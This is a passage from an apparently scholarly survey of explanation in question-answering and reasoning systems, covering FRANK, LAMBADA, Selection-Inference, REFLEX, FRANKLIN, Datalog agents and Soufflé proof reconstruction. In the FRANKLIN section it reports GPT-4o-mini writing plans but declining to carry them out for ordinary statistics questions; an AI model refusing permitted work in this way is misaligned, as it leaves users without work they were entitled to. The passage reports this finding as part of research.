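FRANK originally displayed its trace and its graph. Nuamah and Bundy concede that these suited the system's developers but not ordinary users, since a trace could run to several hundred lines. Their alternative explains one node at a time. The user clicks on a node, and FRANK generates a short English text from that node and the surrounding piece of the graph, which they call an "explanation blanket".

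Its size has two settings. The height is the number of links from the chosen node up to the highest node in the blanket, and the depth is the number of links down to the lowest. This is a blanket around the forecast for country A, with a height and depth of 2:

```
Will A have more people than B in 2030?      2 up
  STEP compare the two figures               1 up
    How many people will A have in 2030?     chosen node
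      STEP fit a straight line               1 down
        A in 2010, A in 2015, A in 2020      2 down
```

The text has up to three parts. "What" comes from the operation the node performs on its children, which here produces a forecast of 14 million. "Why" comes from how the node's parent was split. In this case, the system needed a figure for A because it had to compare A with B. "How" describes how the node combines its children, including which ones it used, so here it would mention a regression on figures from 2010 to 2020. Unlike a user of MYCIN's WHY and HOW, a FRANK user gets both directions at once and can enlarge the blanket to go further.

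Nuamah and Bundy require a blanket to have a sub-goal at the top and sub-goals at the bottom. Because sub-goals and steps alternate, the height and depth, counted in links, must both be even when the starting node is a sub-goal and both odd when it is a step. The rule is sensible because a step is hard to understand without the question it answers and the data it uses.

FRANK's height and depth both default to 1, which is valid only when the chosen node is a step and breaks the rule when it is a sub-goal. For example, a blanket of length 1 around A's forecast would run from "compare the two figures" to "fit a straight line", so it would contain two operations but neither the user's question nor any data.

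The published examples do not show clearly how the software handles this. For each of two questions, Nuamah and Bundy print one explanation of odd length and one of even length. If the chosen node is the same for both, one of them must break the rule. They also set height and depth to the same number in every test, but the top node's blanket must have a height of 0 because nothing lies above that node.

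The software may have counted links differently. In the 2018 description of FRANK, only sub-goals are nodes, and inference rules label the links between them. Each of those links corresponds to two in the later definition, so a length of 1 would run from one sub-goal to the next, and every length in the examples would be even by the later count. This would explain the default but not the height above the top node. Nuamah and Bundy discuss neither problem.

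The sentences come from templates. Each operation has one, with blanks for details such as the property, the subject and the year. The template for a split by time is a statement that FRANK could not find the value for the requested year and tried to infer it from other years, including the earliest and latest of those years. The template for a lookup includes the names of the databases. The wording depends only on the operation, so the same template works for populations, GDP and energy use, much as MYCIN's phrases worked for any rule. Failed operations also have templates, and the graph on the screen shows unanswered sub-goals in grey.

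### France in 2026 and the smallest country in Africa

FRANK displays 69,250,000 as France's population in 2026, rounded from 69,247,799. The explanation, at length 1, is that FRANK fitted a regression to figures from 2010 to 2018 and retrieved facts from the World Bank and Wikidata. The reason given under "why" is that FRANK could not find a figure for 2026, so it used other years.

This summary is reasonable for someone who only wants to know where the number came from. To check the number, a reader would also need the individual figures, the database that supplied each one, and the error bar, all of which the text leaves out. The interface shows the error bar next to the answer, and the user can open the lower nodes to see the data. The "why" is also incomplete. The missing 2026 figure explains why FRANK had to estimate, but FRANK could also have split France into regions and added them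 up, and the template has no blank for why it used years instead.

The second example is the question of which country in Africa had the lowest population in 2010. FRANK returns Seychelles, with the explanation that it found the entities of type "country" located in Africa and calculated the minimum of their populations. In a footnote, Nuamah and Bundy point out that the databases had not returned Saint Helena, Ascension and Tristan da Cunha as a country. That British territory in the South Atlantic has a few thousand inhabitants, far fewer than Seychelles.

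Whether the answer is wrong depends on whether an overseas territory counts as a country, and many people would say it does not. The explanation still has a weakness, because the answer depends on which members are in the set, and the text does not list them. A similar question in the paper, about the lowest *urban* population, has a longer explanation that names seven countries, from Botswana to Cape Verde. That list ends with "etc.", so a reader could not notice if a country were missing.

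The full graph might not help either. When FRANK fails to find a figure, it leaves a failed sub-goal in the graph, like the one for country A's southern region. It never created a sub-goal for Saint Helena's population, so no node turned grey. To notice the gap, a reader would have to check the whole set of countries against an independent list. Such an omission matters most for a minimum or a maximum, because one missing member can change the answer completely. Leaving out Saint Helena would hardly affect a sum of African populations.

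### Six questions and no readers

Nuamah and Bundy aim to show that combining statistics with deduction allows richer explanations than purely statistical machine learning can provide. Their evidence is a table of six questions with FRANK's answers and explanations. They explicitly exclude users' preferences from the study and leave how people use the explanations to later work.

| Question, shortened | Result | Blanket length | Discrepancy |
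|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana's GDP in 1998 | 7,481,000,000 | 1 | |
| France's population in 2026 | 69,250,000 | 1 | |
| African country with the lowest urban population in 2010 | Seychelles | 1 and 2 | |
| Asian country with the highest energy consumption in 2012 | China | 2 | Explanation refers to 2010 |
| Population in 2025 of the European country with the highest GDP in 2010 | 8,176,000 | 3 | Explanation gives 85,632,039 |
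| Will Ghana in 2022 have more people than Belgium in 2030? | True | 1 and 4 | Two different figures for Belgium |

The examples show that FRANK can produce such texts for several kinds of question. They also show that a larger blanket gives a longer text, which is almost inevitable because there are more nodes to describe. Nuamah and Bundy don't compare FRANK's texts with explanations from a purely statistical system, so they support the comparison in their hypothesis only with argument. All six questions have answers, so the templates for failure don't appear.

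Half of the rows contain a discrepancy. In the energy question, the user asks about 2012, but the explanation twice refers to 2010. There are at least three possible causes. FRANK may have parsed the question incorrectly and looked up 2010, in which case the explanation is faithful and exposes a real error. It may have used 2012 while the template inserted the wrong year, which would make the explanation unfaithful. Or someone may have pasted text from another run into the table. The answer doesn't show which is right, because China was probably the largest consumer in both years. The explanation also gives China's consumption as 61093297.293516 without a unit, so a reader could not easily check it against another source.

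The discrepancy in the population of Germany, the country FRANK selects in the next question, is harder to explain as a slip of one digit. Nuamah and Bundy say that the answers are rounded to four significant figures and that the explanations give the full numbers. The explanation's 85,632,039 rounds to 85,630,000, but the answer column has 8,176,000. Even with an extra zero, the answer would be almost 4 million lower. The two numbers probably come from different runs or different nodes.

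The figures for Belgium are 12,224,774 in the shorter explanation and 12,214,670 in the longer one. FRANK queries live databases, so the data may have changed between runs. The difference is too small to affect the comparison with Ghana's 31.9 million.

Copying errors seem the most likely cause. Later in the paper, Nuamah and Bundy refer to the question about Germany by the wrong number and change the year of the GDP figure from 2010 to 2025, which no template could have done. If so, the discrepancies are not evidence that FRANK's explanations are unfaithful, but they do show that a template does little to prevent errors once the text leaves the program. Readers may trust a sentence because a program generated it from a graph, but they also need to know that the graph comes from the run that produced the answer. Storing the answer, the text and the graph under one run number would help, as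 would an automatic check that the year and the final figure match in all three.

### Inside a regression node

Regression is the step where FRANK differs most from a rule-based system. Nuamah and Bundy argue that FRANK can give users meaningful insight even when the regression method is opaque, such as a neural network, because the graph still shows the question that made the regression necessary, the data that went in and the value that came out. FRANK also plots the data points, the fitted curve and the prediction.

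How much this explains depends on the method. For a straight line, FRANK can return the coefficients, and a reader with the data can reproduce the forecast. With a neural network, the reader can see that nine annual figures went in and a forecast came out, but not why the network produced that forecast rather than one 5% higher. The text doesn't show this difference, because the template for a successful regression has blanks for the first and last year but none for the method, so a straight line and a neural network would produce the same sentence.

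In *A Context Mechanism for an Inference-based Question Answering System*, Nuamah, Bundy and Jia describe a version of FRANK that uses linear regression for a user who prefers speed and Gaussian process regression for one who prefers accuracy. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that can fit many shapes of curve. It often fits better than a line, but it has no short list of coefficients that a reader could check by hand.

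Fletcher, Bundy and Nuamah (2021), in *GPy-ABCD*, partly fill this gap with a tool that describes the fitted curve in words. It builds models out of simple parts, such as linear and periodic functions, and keeps the combination that best balances fit against complexity. They tested it on artificial data from the formula 2*x* cos²((*x* − 5)/2), plus noise. By a standard identity, this equals

*x* + *x* cos(*x* − 5),

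which is a straight line plus a wave whose height grows in proportion to *x*. The tool's description has exactly these two components, and it estimates the period of the wave as 6.24, when the true value is 2π, or about 6.28.

A description like this would tell a FRANK user much more than "a regression function". But one artificial example is not much evidence that the tool works on census data. The developers also intended it for questions about the shape of a trend, such as whether population growth in Asia is periodic. Fletcher later combined FRANK with a statistics adviser that handles other types of question, including those about statistical significance, in *Inferential automation of statistical methodologies in a query-answering system*.

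Nuamah and Bundy also planned to let users edit the value of any node and run the inference again, so that a user who doubts a forecast can test it with different data. In their example, FRANK predicts the UK's population in 2025 from past censuses, but the user suspects that Brexit will cause many EU citizens to leave. The user adds a node for the 2021 census with a lower figure, and FRANK recalculates the forecast.

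Such a tool could reveal influences that a proof tree leaves out, such as the gap in country A's regional data, but only if the program repeated the search as well as the arithmetic. Editing a node in the middle of the graph, by contrast, makes everything below that node irrelevant. A user who entered 12 million for A's population in 2030 would learn that the answer changes to no, but not whether 12 million is plausible.

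### Explaining the choices behind the graph

Some later work on FRANK dealt with influences that the 2020 explanations left out, such as the user's situation. When someone asks for the population of London without giving details, Nuamah and colleagues' version of FRANK can fill in the user's location and the date. Without this context, it returned 9,138,891, the population of the city in England. For a user in Ohio, it returned 10,060, the population of London, Ohio. It records the assumed values in the question's alist and passes them to every sub-goal, so a user can see them by opening a node. A year given in the question overrides the assumed one.

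Nuamah and colleagues claim that this makes the system's assumptions transparent to the user. They tested it on a small set of questions and contexts they had made up, and checked the answers by querying the databases by hand. That is a fair test of whether context improves the answers, but one would have to watch people use the system to learn whether they notice an assumption recorded inside a node.

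Bundy and Nuamah (2021), in *Combining Deductive and Statistical Explanations in the FRANK Query Answering System*, addressed a larger omission, the reasons for FRANK's own choices. An abstract for Bundy's talk on this work at the University of Edinburgh's *AIAI Seminar* (2022) calls the approach "whole system reasoning". FRANK explains its inference and also why it chose its databases and the reasoning methods it applied to them. This is close to what Clancey wanted from NEOMYCIN, which could give the strategy behind its questions. It would also explain why FRANK used past years and not regions in the France example, which the templates could not do. The abstract reports that the explanations improved but doesn't say by how much.

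The format of the questions also changed in *ALIST* (Nuamah and Bundy, 2023), which defines the alist as a logic in its own right. The alist includes attributes for a value's explanation, source and uncertainty, so each value can carry its own explanation when another program receives it. The paper also groups the ways of splitting a question into more general types. A split by place becomes one kind of partition, which could also divide a product into its components, and a split by time becomes one kind of sequence.

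FRANK could use trained neural networks for individual steps, but it still had a fixed set of operations and no sophisticated way to choose among them. Nuamah (2021) lists these limitations in *Deep Algorithmic Question Answering* and proposes training a model to predict which split to try next and how to combine the results. People could still inspect the graph, but a learned model would determine its shape, so a full explanation would also have to cover that model's choices. A later system, FRANKLIN, tested language models inside a recursive program of this kind.

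## Language models run inside a recursive program

FRANK can split a question only in ways that someone has programmed. A language model can attempt almost any small question in plain English, but when it writes out a long argument in one go, nothing ensures that the steps connect. Several research groups have combined the two approaches. Ordinary code stores the tree of sub-goals, selects which one to work on next and combines the results. At each node, the code sends the language model one short question. The record looks much like FRANK's inference graph, except that a language model answers the question at each node.

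### LAMBADA: from the goal back to the facts

*LAMBADA* (Kazemi, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applied this design to logic puzzles in English. A puzzle consists of facts ("Dave is young"), rules ("cold things are blue") and a goal, such as "Dave is not green". The program must decide whether the facts and rules prove the goal, disprove it or do neither. Like MYCIN, it uses backward chaining.

The program calls the language model through four modules, each prompted with a few solved examples of its own. In the first, Fact Check, the model picks the fact most relevant to the goal, and a second prompt has it decide whether that fact proves the goal, contradicts it or does neither. If it does neither, the program sets the fact aside and tries once more.

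If no fact settles the goal, Rule Selection looks for rules whose conclusion is about the same thing. Goal Decomposition then turns the conditions of a chosen rule into sub-goals. For the goal "Dave is blue" and the rule "cold things are blue", the sub-goal is "Dave is cold". The program calls itself on each sub-goal in turn. If it proves them all, the last module, Sign Agreement, checks whether the goal and the rule's conclusion are both positive or both negative. The program has proved the goal if they match and disproved it if they don't.

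The program can prove a goal through any one of its rules (OR branching), but must prove every condition of the rule it uses (AND branching). It tries short rules first, because they are likely to have fewer conditions, and stops following a branch at a fixed depth. The code works out the answer to the whole puzzle from the modules' replies, rather than prompting a model for it.

A cache saves the program from asking the same thing twice, but it has to account for the depth limit. A proof found with three levels left to search also holds with four levels left. An "unknown" result carries over only to searches with fewer levels left, because a deeper search might find a proof. A separate loop check, like the textbook's, prevents circular reasoning.

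### Is Dave green?

Kazemi and colleagues print one search, which they chose because it was long. The goal is "Dave is not green". No fact settles it, but Rules 3 and 6 have conclusions about being green. The program starts with Rule 6, the shorter one, which requires Dave to be nice and kind. To check whether Dave is nice, it finds Rule 2, which requires him to be green.

A person would stop here, since this is the original question negated, but LAMBADA's loop check catches only exact repeats, so the program continues. It tries Rule 6 again, reaches "Dave is nice" a second time and drops the rule. It then tries Rule 3, which requires Dave to be blue and cold. Under Rule 5, Dave is blue if he is cold, but no fact establishes whether he is cold, and the branch reaches the depth limit.

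Back at the top, the program turns to Rule 3, with the cache supplying many of the replies. It comes to "Dave is cold" again, but now it has levels to spare, and Rule 8 leads to a proof:

```
Dave is not green                  disproved
  STEP Rule 3                      signs differ
    Dave is blue                   proved
      STEP Rule 5
        Dave is cold               proved
          STEP Rule 8
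            Dave is kind           proved
              STEP Rule 4
                Dave is white      fact
                Dave is young      fact
            Dave is young          from the cache
    Dave is cold                   from the cache
```

Everything that Rule 3 requires is true, so Dave is green and the goal is false.

The search failed to prove "Dave is cold" in the first branch because the program reached its depth limit, but it succeeded in the second. A reader who sees only the failed node could wrongly conclude that the puzzle doesn't settle whether Dave is cold. Unlike the repeated nodes for country A's population, these two can be merged only if the graph stores the remaining depth with each result.

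Some modules' mistakes are easier to spot than others. If Sign Agreement had been wrong at the top, the answer would have changed to "proved" with the same sub-goals and rules underneath, and a careful reader could have caught the mistake. But if Rule Selection misses a rule, the graph has no node for it, just as FRANK's graph had no node for Saint Helena. When Kazemi and colleagues tested the modules separately, Sign Agreement was almost perfect and Rule Selection was the weakest. This fits the whole program's errors, since its "proved" and "disproved" verdicts were mostly right but it returned "unknown" for several goals that had a proof or a disproof.

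### Correct answers with incorrect proofs

Kazemi and colleagues compared LAMBADA with chain of thought, in which the model writes its reasoning and its answer in one continuous text. They ran both methods on PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, using puzzles from three benchmarks. ProofWriter consists of computer-generated puzzles that need up to five rules in a row. PrOntoQA's puzzles have several paths to follow, only one of which leads to the proof. ParaRules uses sentences that crowd workers rewrote in more natural English.

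LAMBADA's accuracy was 44% higher, in relative terms, than chain of thought's on the hardest ProofWriter puzzles with all three verdicts possible. The relative gain was 37% on the hardest PrOntoQA puzzles and 43% on ParaRules. A relative gain of 44% would raise an accuracy of 50% to 72%.

When Kazemi and colleagues removed the "unknown" puzzles from ProofWriter, chain of thought became much more accurate, even on puzzles that needed five rules. To find out why, they read the model's reasoning on 50 five-rule puzzles it had answered correctly. Only 28% of the proofs were correct, and in 48% of the puzzles the model had made up a fact or a rule. In one puzzle, the question was whether the bear likes the cow, and the model wrote that this was one of the given facts. The answer was right, but it had to be derived from the rules. The dog is young and blue, so by one rule it likes the bear, and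 by another rule the bear therefore likes the cow.

Such guesses were often right because goals with the word "not" were mostly false and goals without it were mostly true. Including the "unknown" puzzles made this pattern much less useful, which may be why chain of thought then fell behind. Answer accuracy was a poor measure of proof quality here.

LAMBADA's proofs were mostly correct in a similar check. The samples were small and included only puzzles answered correctly, so the check doesn't cover the reasoning behind wrong answers. In another experiment, Kazemi and colleagues had PaLM write its whole chain of thought backward, from the goal to the facts. Its answers were about as accurate as before, but its proofs were substantially worse. Working backward therefore isn't enough to produce LAMBADA's improvement without a program that enforces the steps.

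PaLM dates from 2022, and there is no reason to expect the 28% figure to hold for a current model. The check also covered only whether the written proofs were valid. Researchers have altered written steps to test the separate question of whether those steps produce the answer.

### Selection-Inference: from the facts forward

The earlier *Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) describes a program that works in the other direction. It repeats two operations. In Selection, a language model reads the question and the list of known statements and picks a few that belong together. In Inference, the model receives only these statements and writes down what follows from them. The program then adds the new statement to the list. After a fixed number of rounds, it takes the last inference as the answer.

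In one example, the question is what colour Greg is. The list includes the facts that Greg is a lion, that Brian is a lion and that Brian is white. Selection picks the two facts about Brian, and Inference concludes that lions are white. In the next round, Selection picks this conclusion and the fact that Greg is a lion, and Inference concludes that Greg is white. (The first step is a generalisation from one lion, but the puzzle calls for it.)

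This record shows what follows from what, but it has no sub-goals, so a reader can't look up why the program drew a conclusion. Sometimes the program drew one for no good reason. In another run, where the question was about a lion, it first concluded that swans are often grey and only then reached the useful conclusion about lions. To get a proof tree from the record, a reader has to work back from the answer and discard everything the answer doesn't depend on.

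Creswell and colleagues tested the program on ten reasoning tasks with a model of 7 billion parameters. It answered correctly 58.75% of the time, against 41.32% for the same model with chain of thought and 2.94% for the model alone. A model 40 times as large reached 44.03% with chain of thought. The 2.94% is misleading because the model had to produce the exact wording of the answer. When the small model alone only had to choose among listed options, it reached 57.31%, though the two tests aren't equivalent because listed options make guessing easier. Chain of thought is the fairer comparison, and the program improved on it by about 17 points with the same model.

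A separate test measured proofs on ProofWriter, a dataset that comes with correct proofs. It compared a model trained on single steps of selection and inference with one trained to write the whole proof at once. The score was the number of steps that the model's proof shared with the correct one, divided by the number of distinct steps in the two combined. The model trained on single steps scored significantly higher. The other model got most of the steps but often put them in the wrong order, repeated them or added unnecessary ones.

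In Kazemi and colleagues' tests with PaLM, LAMBADA's accuracy was 56% higher than Selection-Inference's on the hardest ProofWriter puzzles and more than twice as high on the hardest PrOntoQA ones. One difficulty for Selection-Inference is that its list of statements grows with every round, so there are more combinations to choose from. It also repeats conclusions. On the five-rule puzzles where it wrongly returned "unknown", it drew five different conclusions only 29% of the time, and in 7% of cases it drew the same one five times. It also made almost 12 times as many calls to the language model as LAMBADA on the five-rule puzzles.

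### What happens inside a node

Creswell and colleagues call their reasoning trace "causal", meaning that each step depends on the one before. Their argument rests on restrictions on the two operations, Inference and Selection. The model doesn't receive the question during Inference, so it can't choose an answer first and then write a justification for it. It does receive the question during Selection, but there it only scores every statement in the list, and the program takes the one with the highest score. Creswell and colleagues introduced this restriction because the model often made up facts when they let it write its selections freely. Creswell and Shanahan kept the restriction in a follow-up, *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022).

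The program thus fixes which outputs go into which step. It doesn't fix what the language model does with them.

Suppose a language model makes the forecast for country A. The program passes it the country's name and the figures 10, 11 and 12 million, and the model returns 14 million. The graph shows three lookups leading to a forecast. But the model may have repeated a published forecast of 14 million from its training data, in which case the three figures had no influence on the answer. The links are faithful only in the sense that the program passed these figures to this node.

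A neural network inside one of FRANK's regression nodes is also opaque, but it doesn't raise this problem to the same extent. If it has learned only from the figures it receives, it has nothing else to base a forecast on. A language model can also draw on its training data, which no node in the graph represents.

The logic puzzles largely avoid the problem, because a model can't learn from training data whether Dave is kind. Kazemi and colleagues also replaced the names, animals, adjectives and verbs in the ProofWriter puzzles with words that did not appear in their solved examples. LAMBADA's accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the modules used the text they were given. This is only weak evidence about questions on real countries. Creswell and colleagues suspect that their larger model sometimes relied on general knowledge, such as that sheep are afraid of wolves, when a puzzle stated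 something else. They didn't test this.

A program can reduce the risk by withholding information from the model, as Selection-Inference does with the question. In the example, the program could give the model the three figures and ask for a straight-line forecast without naming the country. It could also compute the regression in code, without the model. For many questions neither is possible, because the program needs the model's general knowledge.

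### REFLEX: repairing contradictions

When a language model answers many small questions separately, its answers can contradict each other. *Language Models with Rationality* (2023) describes REFLEX, a system that adds a layer above the model to find these contradictions and try to resolve them. The layer is a "belief graph" of statements and the logical connections between them.

Suppose a model, when asked about each statement separately, accepts that A has more people than B, B has more than C, and C has more than A. These statements can't all be true. Reversing any one of them removes the contradiction, but if the system reverses the wrong one, its graph will be consistent and still contain a false statement.

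In the reported results, REFLEX made the answers significantly more consistent without reducing their accuracy. That is a good reason to use it for explanations, but it is not evidence that the repaired answers are more often right. If REFLEX reverses an answer, the graph's chain of statements explains the answer of the whole system, which the language model would not have given by itself.

### FRANKLIN: planning apart from lookup and arithmetic

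FRANKLIN, short for FRANK Library of Ideal Narratives, is a set of test questions modelled on the ones FRANK answers. *Evaluating the Meta- and Object-Level Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Ferguson, Guillou and colleagues, 2025) uses it to test which parts of FRANK's work a language model can do without FRANK's program. The models received only a prompt, so no code maintained a tree for them.

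The set has 400 questions, 100 of each of four types. The first type asks for a forecast, such as a country's population in a future year. The second asks which country in a region had the highest or lowest value in a past year, such as the highest energy consumption in Eastern Europe in 2019. The third combines the two, for example by asking for a forecast of the 2027 urban population of whichever Western European country had the lowest GDP in 2011. The fourth probably compares two countries. It has the same label as the second, "region comparison", but this may be a slip, because Ferguson and colleagues put the number of possible questions of this type at 15.9 million, which is 249 × 249 × 256, and the set covers 249 countries.

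Each question comes with a model account of how FRANK would answer it. Ferguson and colleagues label each step as meta-level (planning, mostly by setting sub-goals) or object-level (carrying out the plan, with steps such as lookups and calculations). In the energy question, deciding to get a list of the countries in Eastern Europe is a meta-level step, and finding ten of them is an object-level step.

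They separated the two kinds of work with two studies. In the first, they simply asked four models to answer the questions. In the second, they first asked for a plan, with an instruction not to answer the question, and then told the model to carry out the plan. They used 64 questions from FRANKLIN and 64 from each of three other question sets. Four people rated each response, and the majority decided. These are the results for FRANKLIN:

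| Model | No answer when asked directly | No answer after planning | Rational approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 88% | 33% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 5% | 95% |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 75% | 16% | 95% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53% | 100% | 83% |

The models usually produced a sensible plan, and three of them attempted an answer far more often when they planned first. GPT-4o-mini wrote plans but declined to carry them out, which Ferguson and colleagues suspect was due to its safety restrictions.

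The raters judged only whether a response contained an answer, so the table doesn't show how often the answers were right. When Ferguson and colleagues checked a small sample, they found three kinds of error. In one response, the model gave Hawaii's 2017 population as 1.42 million "according to the World Bank", which has no such figure. Another response gave Togo's 2020 population as 8.43 million when the correct figure was 8,442,580. In a third, the model multiplied 12,600,000 by 0.998 and got 12,492,000 instead of 12,574,800.

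The Hawaii error is the most serious for an explanation because the sentence gives a value and a source, as a leaf lookup would, but no lookup took place. In FRANK's graph, a leaf exists because the program queried a database.

In a later study, *Exploring the Meta-level Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Ferguson, Bundy and Nuamah (2026) gave models real tools to answer 20 types of question about World Bank data. The 22 tools included 7 for retrieving data and 13 for arithmetic. The model chose a tool, the program ran it and returned the result, and this continued until the model submitted an answer. The researchers compared the tools each model used with a list of "essential actions" for the question, so they measured the answer separately from how the model reached it.

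Without worked examples of the tools, Qwen 3 32B got 84% of the answers right and performed an average of 81% of the essential actions. The larger Llama 3.3 70B scored 39% and 28%, mostly because it made up the codes that identify the World Bank's data series. Unlike in the earlier study, none of the models made up data values; they always tried to retrieve them.

Some models still did simple arithmetic in their own text, even though the prompt told them to use a tool whenever one was available. The answer could be right, but the record of tool calls was then missing a step that led to it. Without the arithmetic tools, models had to do all the arithmetic in text and were less accurate, by about 10 percentage points for Qwen 3 32B. The models in both studies were mostly small, and stronger ones now exist, so the error rates will become outdated sooner than the method used to measure them.

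### Agents that write rules or edit a proof

LAMBADA used a language model to match rules with facts. Some newer systems do the matching with exact software and use the model to write the rules or plan the proof. These systems are agents, meaning that a language model chooses an action, receives the result and then chooses the next action.

*Cache the Knowledge, Not Just the Prompt* (Pinheiro, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about a database by writing rules in Datalog. In one session, the agent is asked to find one person's ancestors. It writes two rules that define an ancestor and a third that picks out the ancestors of that person. The Datalog engine derives 2,824 ancestor relationships across the whole family and returns 34 names. The agent is then asked which of these ancestors are women. The engine has kept the earlier rules and their results, so the agent needs only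 one more rule to get the 17 names.

Pinheiro's aim is to save time and text. On a database of 13 million facts, Claude Haiku 5.5 took a median of 31 seconds to answer seven related questions this way, compared with 48 seconds using SQL and 56 using Python. With extended reasoning, the models were as accurate in Datalog as in the other languages. The engine sends the agent the answers, the number of facts that changed and a few examples, but not the chain of parents that makes someone an ancestor. Other software could produce that chain from the rules and facts, as a Datalog proof tree.

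This division of labour moves the opaque part to the agent's writing of the rules. Once the agent has written a rule, the engine applies it exactly and can't ignore its inputs. But the agent might write the wrong rule. If it swapped the two names in the ancestor relation, the engine would derive the person's descendants instead of the ancestors, and every step would be valid. A reader would have to compare the rule with the original question to find the mistake.

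In *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (Xu, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a language model edits a proof tree directly. The tree's goals and proof operations are much like the sub-goals and steps of an inference graph. In the paper's example, the task is to prove that inserting an element into a sorted tree of data adds that element and keeps all the others. The model chooses induction, and the proof assistant Isabelle works out the two cases that remain, an empty tree and a tree with branches. The agent finishes only when Isabelle has accepted a proof of every goal.

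This agent proved 99.6% of the problems in miniF2F, a collection of formal mathematics problems, and 89.2% of those in a benchmark on verifying programs. These scores aren't comparable with LAMBADA's, because these problems are different and much harder. The tree is again meant to save money. On problems that both agents solved, an Amazon agent that edits proofs as ordinary text cost 2.3 to 4.7 times as much as this one.

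The language model gets the tree back, usually shortened by omitting unchanged parts and collapsing finished branches. A person could read the full tree, and because Isabelle checks its steps, they would be correct whatever led the model to choose them. The tree would still be an incomplete record of the agent's work, since the model can change or delete nodes and the finished tree may not include its failed attempts. Some nodes also contain only the operation "Obvious", which passes a goal to an automatic prover. For these nodes, the tree shows that the prover succeeded but doesn't include the proof.

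## Recorded derivations and reconstructed proofs: what can be guaranteed

A proof that Isabelle has checked establishes a system's answer but doesn't record how the system found it. People use "explanation" for proofs, for records of a run, and for bare lists of premises. A *recorded trace* lists the system's steps in order. A *reconstructed proof* is a valid derivation that a program works out after the run. A *justification* is a set of premises that is enough to derive the answer, but not if any premise is removed.

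### Three edges and two proofs

A Datalog program consists of if-then rules, which an engine applies to the facts in a database. The engine adds the conclusions to the facts and repeats until a round produces nothing new. MYCIN and LAMBADA start from a question, so they have sub-goals to record. A typical Datalog engine instead starts from the facts, derives everything it can, whether or not anyone will ask about it, and finishes with a large collection of facts but no proof trees.

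Suppose a map has three one-way edges, a-b, b-c and a-c, and the program has two rules:

```
Rule 1   y is reachable from x if there is an edge x-y
Rule 2   z is reachable from x if there is an edge x-y
         and z is reachable from y
```

In the first round, Rule 1 turns each edge into a reachability fact, so the engine adds "c is reachable from a". In the second round, Rule 2 combines the edge a-b with the fact that c is reachable from b, and arrives at "c is reachable from a" again. The engine already has this fact, so it adds nothing and stops. The fact now has two proofs:

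```
c is reachable from a
  STEP Rule 1
    edge a-c                   lookup

c is reachable from a
  STEP Rule 2
    edge a-b                   lookup
    c is reachable from b
      STEP Rule 1
        edge b-c               lookup
```

The engine added the fact because of the edge a-c, so the direct proof is the faithful one. But a tool that searches the finished facts for a proof might try Rule 2 first and print the proof through b, and a reader who checked every line would find no mistake.

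A faithful proof need not show what the answer depends on. Here the proof contained only the fact a-c, but deleting that fact doesn't change the answer, because c is still reachable from a through the other two edges. The answer is lost only if one of those edges is deleted too.

The answer has two justifications, {a-c} and {a-b, b-c}. Both are minimal because neither contains a superfluous statement, though one is larger. Stardog, a database system that draws inferences from its data, returns a justification when a user asks about an inferred statement, and can arrange it as a proof tree. Its manual describes the output as the minimal set of statements "needed for the inference to hold". By default, Stardog returns only one such set. A user who saw {a-c} and took "needed" literally would expect the answer to change if a-c were deleted. It would still follow from {a-b, b-c}, but the user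 would have to request more explanations to see that.

Bogaerts, Calautti and colleagues (2026), in *Why(-Not)-Provenance for Datalog with Negation*, use the same three edges, followed by c-d and d-e. There are again two paths from a to e, one through b and one that skips it. Both need c-d and d-e, so deleting either of those edges does make the answer underivable. Finding the facts that every proof needs requires comparing all the proofs.

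A fact's *why-provenance* is the standard term for the collection of leaf sets from all its proof trees. Some of these sets are not justifications. If the first map also had an edge c-a, a proof could go from a through b to c, back to a, and then directly to c. Its leaves would include all four edges, although a-c alone would be enough. Bogaerts and colleagues note that deciding whether a given set of facts belongs to the why-provenance is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large database.

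### What each kind of explanation guarantees

| | About this run | About the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded trace | The engine performed these operations | Nothing, unless the steps are also valid |
| Reconstructed proof | Nothing | It follows from these facts by these rules |
| Justification | Nothing | It follows from these facts, and from no smaller part of them |

All this assumes that the recorder or the proof tool works correctly. Even then, unless the facts and rules are true, a proof or a justification does not show that the answer is true.

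A bug in the engine shows how the guarantees differ. If the engine mistakenly follows edges in both directions, it will conclude that a is reachable from c, which is false on this map. A trace would show the engine using the edge a-c backwards, so a programmer could see the fault at once. A reconstruction tool that applied the rules correctly would find no proof, which would usefully warn the programmer of a problem but not locate it.

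The same engine might also get from b to c by going backwards to a and then along a-c. Its conclusion that c is reachable from b would be correct, because the edge b-c exists. A reconstruction tool would then print a valid proof from b-c, which would conceal the bug.

### How Soufflé rebuilds a proof

Soufflé is an open-source Datalog engine used for tasks such as analysing large programs. *Provenance for Large-scale Datalog* (Zhao, Subotić and Scholz, 2019) describes how Soufflé produces proof trees. The obvious method, storing each fact with the premises it came from, took up to 100 times as much memory on a simple reachability test with 2,000 facts.

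Soufflé instead stores two small numbers with each fact, the number of the rule that produced it and the height of its lowest proof tree. A fact from the database has height 0. If a rule derives a fact from premises with heights *h*₁, ..., *h*ₙ, the new fact has height

max(*h*₁, ..., *h*ₙ) + 1.

The direct proof that c is reachable from a has height 1, and the proof through b has height 2. Soufflé keeps the lower number, so it records "Rule 1, height 1" for this fact.

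When a user asks for an explanation, Soufflé works backwards from the conclusion. It takes the rule in the note and searches the finished set of facts for some that satisfy the rule's conditions and have a lower height than the conclusion, then does the same for each of those facts. Because the height falls at every level, the search can't loop and must end in the database. Zhao and colleagues prove that the result is always a valid proof of the lowest possible height. They chose height because users look at a few levels at a time, and a lower tree takes fewer requests to explore.

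They do not claim that the tree shows how the engine first derived the fact, and it often may not. Suppose a-c is not in the database, and the engine derives it from other records by a proof of height 6. Rule 1 then gives "c is reachable from a" a height of 7. One round later, the route through b gives the same fact a height of 2, and Soufflé overwrites the old note. The user will see the proof through b, although the engine had already derived the fact by rule 1 and may have begun to use it. Zhao and colleagues print a similar case from a software analysis, in which a height drops from 7 to 3.

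Equal heights cause a different problem. If the map had edges a-d and d-c instead of a-c, one route would go through b and another through d. Both would use Rule 2 and have height 2, so the note would fit either. Soufflé returns whichever it finds first, which is enough for a valid proof.

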